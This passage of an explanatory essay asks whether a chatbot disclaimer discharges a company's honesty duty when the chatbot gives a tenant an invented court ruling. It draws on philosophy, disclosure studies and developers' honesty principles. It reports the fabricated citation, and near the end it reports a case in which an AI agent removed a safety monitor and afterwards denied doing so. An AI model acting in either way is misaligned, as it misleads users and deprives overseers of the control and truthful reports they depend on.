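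The distinction gives the company little help, because the screen also contained a false statement. The invented ruling misled the tenant, even though it may not count as a lie, since philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that a chatbot's output better fits what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for the truth.

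The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has a more basic objection to the first position. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and a 2006 essay, *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, she argues that organisations can be transparent without communicating. They are transparent if they put material where people could find it, whether or not anyone does. To communicate, they have to consider a particular audience and what it can find, follow and assess. The company disclosed that its chatbot makes mistakes, but if it never considered whether users would see the disclosure, it did not try to communicate with them.

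### Making it reasonably noticeable

The second position holds each side responsible for what it controls. The company decides where the disclosure goes and how large it is, and the user decides whether to read it. This prevents a company from benefiting from small print it expects people to miss. It also gives designers a standard they can meet before the product has any users, which the third position does not.

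The weakness of the reasonable-person test is that the reasonable person is imaginary. Real people often miss notices that look adequate in a screenshot, as most readers of the German nutrition texts seem to have done. A designer or judge checking a screen to see whether a notice is clear already knows to look for it.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that better notices would solve the problem. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that disclosure fails in many fields, including loans, medical consent and online contracts. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well. Simplifying a notice doesn't make the decision simple. Notices also accumulate, so even if each is worth reading, nobody has time for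 them all, and ignoring most of them is sensible. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure can do harm, because it gives lawmakers an easy alternative to stronger rules and companies a defence when something goes wrong.

Defenders of disclosure often point to restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) later disputed the health benefit, attributing the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures.

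A disclaimer that is always on screen can't help the tenant choose which answers to check, whereas a hygiene grade at least helps customers choose between restaurants. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is therefore strong against permanent disclaimers but weaker against a cue that appears only beside doubtful claims.

### Getting it across

*How to Do Things with Words* (1962), by the philosopher J. L. Austin, provides a basis for the third position. Austin held that some of the things people do by speaking, such as warning, depend on the listener. He has not warned an audience, he argued, unless it "hears what I say and takes what I say in a certain sense". By this standard, the company at most tried to warn a tenant who didn't see the line.

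If a company's own tests show that users miss a disclosure, and the company leaves it unchanged, it can't even claim to be trying to inform them. Similarly, someone who leaves a warning on an answering machine they know is broken has not made a serious attempt to warn anyone.

But requiring every user to take in the message would be too strict. A friend who gives you a clear warning isn't dishonest just because you were looking at your phone. The requirement would also reward companies for using pop-ups and alarming language to get attention, which could make people overestimate the danger.

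A duty to design disclosures that people will notice and understand, and to test whether they do, avoids most of these problems. The company has to find out what ordinary users understand and act on the results, but it isn't at fault for each person who ignores the disclosure. This duty doesn't settle how many people must understand, and no argument about honesty shows that 60% is too few and 90% is enough. The threshold should depend on how much harm a user's mistake would do and how easily the company could prevent it by other means.

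One could object that this is a duty of care, and that a company that never tests its disclaimer is careless but not dishonest. That seems right if the company believes users see the disclaimer. It is less convincing if the company has evidence that they don't and still tells the public that it warns its users.

### A disclosure that made advice worse

All three positions assume that disclosing the truth does no harm. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore challenged this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate the value of coins in several jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars more closely, advised them. The researchers paid some advisers more for accurate estimates and others more for high ones, which gave the second group a reason to exaggerate. Only some of the estimators advised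 by the second group learned of this conflict of interest.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Paid for high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When the conflict was disclosed, advisers raised their advice by a further $4. Estimators discounted the advice more, by about $6 instead of $3.35, but the extra discount was smaller than the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, while their advisers earned more.

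Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after a disclosure because they expect their advice to be discounted, or because they feel freer to do so when the other person has been warned. The second explanation, called moral licensing, is more troubling for anyone who sees disclosure as a way of being honest.

Later experiments show that the effect depends on the situation. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters gave their result in the title of their 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and they gave better advice as a result. The coin-jar advisers didn't have that option, and they were students advising strangers, with no reputation to protect.

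The analogy with chatbots is loose. The tenant's disclaimer is about mistakes, not payments, and a line of text below a model's answer doesn't make the model exaggerate. If licensing occurs, it is more likely to affect the people who build the product. They may feel less pressure to prevent invented sources once there is a disclaimer, though no experiment described here tests that. Sah and Loewenstein's result suggests it would be more useful to disclose how often a chatbot invents sources, because a company that had to publish that number would have a reason to lower it.

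### Three versions of the tenant

Whether the company met its duty depends partly on whether and how the tenant engaged with the line. The table shows what each position implies about the general warning in three versions of the case.

| | Never saw the line | Saw it and chose to ignore it | Stopped seeing it after 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Available** | Duty met | Duty met | Duty met |
| **Reasonably noticeable** | Not met if the line is easy to miss | Met | Met at first, doubtful later |
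| **Designed and tested for uptake** | Met only if tests with ordinary users gave good results | Met for this user | Met only if the company also tested regular users |

The three positions differ most clearly in the case of the tenant who never saw the line. Under the first, she alone is to blame for missing it. Under the second, whether the company met its duty of honesty depends on the design, regardless of whether she saw the line. Under the third, it depends on what the company did to find out whether people like her would see it.

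The company's defence is strongest against the tenant who read the line and decided not to check. She knew the system could be wrong and took a risk, perhaps a sensible one if its answers are usually right. But she accepted only the risk that the line described, and didn't agree to rely on invented evidence. Most people would take "mistakes" to mean a wrong figure or an outdated rule, and a citation to a court ruling seems to protect against both.

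The tenant who stopped seeing the line is harder to classify. She understood it once, and would probably still say that chatbots make mistakes if someone asked, but the line no longer reminds her. Meanwhile, after a hundred answers that seemed right, she has come to see the chatbot as reliable. The company could have predicted this, since habituation is well known, so an initial test with new users isn't enough. Making the line more prominent would be a poor remedy, because she would get used to that too.

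Users who fully absorb a disclaimer can still be misled by an invented source. Suppose a chatbot cites sources in half of its answers, and that 2% of the answers with sources are wrong, compared with 8% of those without. Overall, 5% of its answers are wrong. A tenant who has absorbed the disclaimer and knows these figures should be 95% confident in an average answer, but 98% confident in one that cites a court ruling. An invented ruling would therefore outweigh the warning even for an informed and rational reader. Real readers also tend to trust answers more when they include references, even irrelevant ones.

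This is why a general warning can't make up for a specific falsehood. If a colleague tells you every morning that they sometimes get things wrong, and then hands you a reference they made up, they have not been honest about the reference. Under the first position, the company meets its whole duty by showing the disclaimer, but the tenant's main complaint is about the answer above it.

### What the model owes and what the company owes

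The model's part of the duty is to be honest in what it writes. If it has no good basis for the 60-day figure, it should express doubt beside the figure, and if it can't identify a ruling, it should not cite one. The disclaimer does not excuse the model, which may have no information that a disclaimer exists. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, notes that when other companies build on those models, the model cannot determine how its messages relate to what the end user sees (OpenAI, 2025).

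One of OpenAI's examples in that document suggests that even a nearby hedge would not excuse the invented ruling. In the example, a user asks for a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. If the model makes one up, OpenAI counts it as a violation even when the model adds "I believe", and as a worse one when the model adds no qualification. A court ruling is like a hash because an approximate one is useless. If a hedge in the same sentence doesn't excuse an invention, a disclaimer at the bottom of the window doesn't either.

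The company has duties that the model can't carry out. It chooses the size, colour and position of the line, and it can show the answer to thousands of people and ask what they noticed. It can also check automatically whether a cited ruling exists before displaying it. That check would have helped the tenant far more than a better disclaimer, and it wouldn't have depended on her attention.

How blameworthy a company is depends on what it knows and intends. If it makes a disclosure hard to see so that people will miss it, it is deceiving them, even if the disclosure is true. If it tries to make the disclosure noticeable and fails, it has made a mistake. A company might also suspect that nobody reads the disclosure but avoid testing it so that it can keep claiming ignorance. That may be legally prudent, but ignorance is a poor moral excuse when the company chose not to find out.

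Separating the duties shouldn't let the company blame the model, because the company trained or chose it and put its answers in front of customers. When one business supplies the model and another designs the screen, each controls something the other doesn't. The supplier can make invented sources rarer, and the designer can test its own layout.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic's current constitution, dated January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from training the model on a simple list of rules. Under the constitution, Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive" anyone it deals with. This rules out white lies, as well as false impressions created through selective framing or through true statements like Saint Athanasius's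 answer.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of one Claude model, lists similar properties. They include calibration (expressing an appropriate degree of uncertainty), avoiding "technically-true-but-misleading statements", and not giving vague or heavily hedged answers to avoid commitment. Without the last property, a model could satisfy a duty to admit uncertainty by hedging everything, which would make its hedges as uninformative as a standing disclaimer.

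OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August update had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the October text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

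The October 2025 version has more detail on honesty and forbids both "lying by commission", meaning intentionally untrue statements, and "lying by omission", meaning withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. When honesty conflicts with protecting confidential information, OpenAI ranks a lie of omission as less bad than a lie of commission, which is close to the traditional view that Saul rejects. When the model is uncertain, OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer, which is what the tenant received, as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer.

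That version also includes a rule of thumb that the model should express uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly when the stakes are high. This is closer to the third position than to the first, since the aim is to affect what the user does. The tenant was about to let a legal deadline pass, so the model should have expressed even moderate doubt in its answer.

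The two companies differ more over what their business customers may override. In the October 2025 Spec, developers can explicitly override the default rule against lying. In one example, a developer tells a chatbot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI treats "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as an acceptable reply, but notes that a developer who uses the model to mislead people may break its usage policies. Anthropic also lets businesses give Claude another name and keep the underlying model private, but Claude may only decline to answer and should not deny being Claude. Anthropic's rule protects the user better, because a refusal at least shows that the chatbot is withholding something.

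The October 2026 Spec also requires honesty about what the system does with a user's information. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the change, reports that the model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something if it doesn't know whether that is true. This rule covers statements that could easily contradict the interface, such as "I've deleted that" when the product has kept the information. The model should also answer fully and accurately when users ask how it used their earlier conversations, but this helps only users who think to ask.

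Mowshowitz quotes another passage, under which the model should consider "how the user might respond to relevant information" but should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself. With the tenant who ignored the warning, the model could therefore point out that the deadline matters and suggest confirming it, while leaving her to decide whether to check.

Both documents mainly cover what a model writes and does, and neither covers the interface in much detail. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Spec as an account of how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's ban on misleading true statements applies to Claude's answers, not to the size of the disclaimer text below them. A model could therefore follow either document perfectly even if no user saw the product's disclaimer.

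OpenAI's Model Spec includes some promises about the company, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as commitments about how OpenAI trains and deploys its models. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, and provides it "primarily through this Model Spec". Mowshowitz found this part unchanged in 2026. But few users are likely to open such a long document, so publishing it satisfies the first position and little more. Journalists and researchers can use it to hold the company to its commitments.

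OpenAI has also built a set of tests, presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), that measure how well its models follow the Spec. The results matter because the company acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec yet. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI made public a week before the October update, in which an AI agent took out a monitor installed for safety and afterwards denied it.

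The company could make a similar promise about its interface. It would not rely on a disclaimer as a safeguard unless tests in ordinary use, including tests with long-time users, showed that people noticed and understood it. It would also publish the results and how often its products display sources that don't exist.
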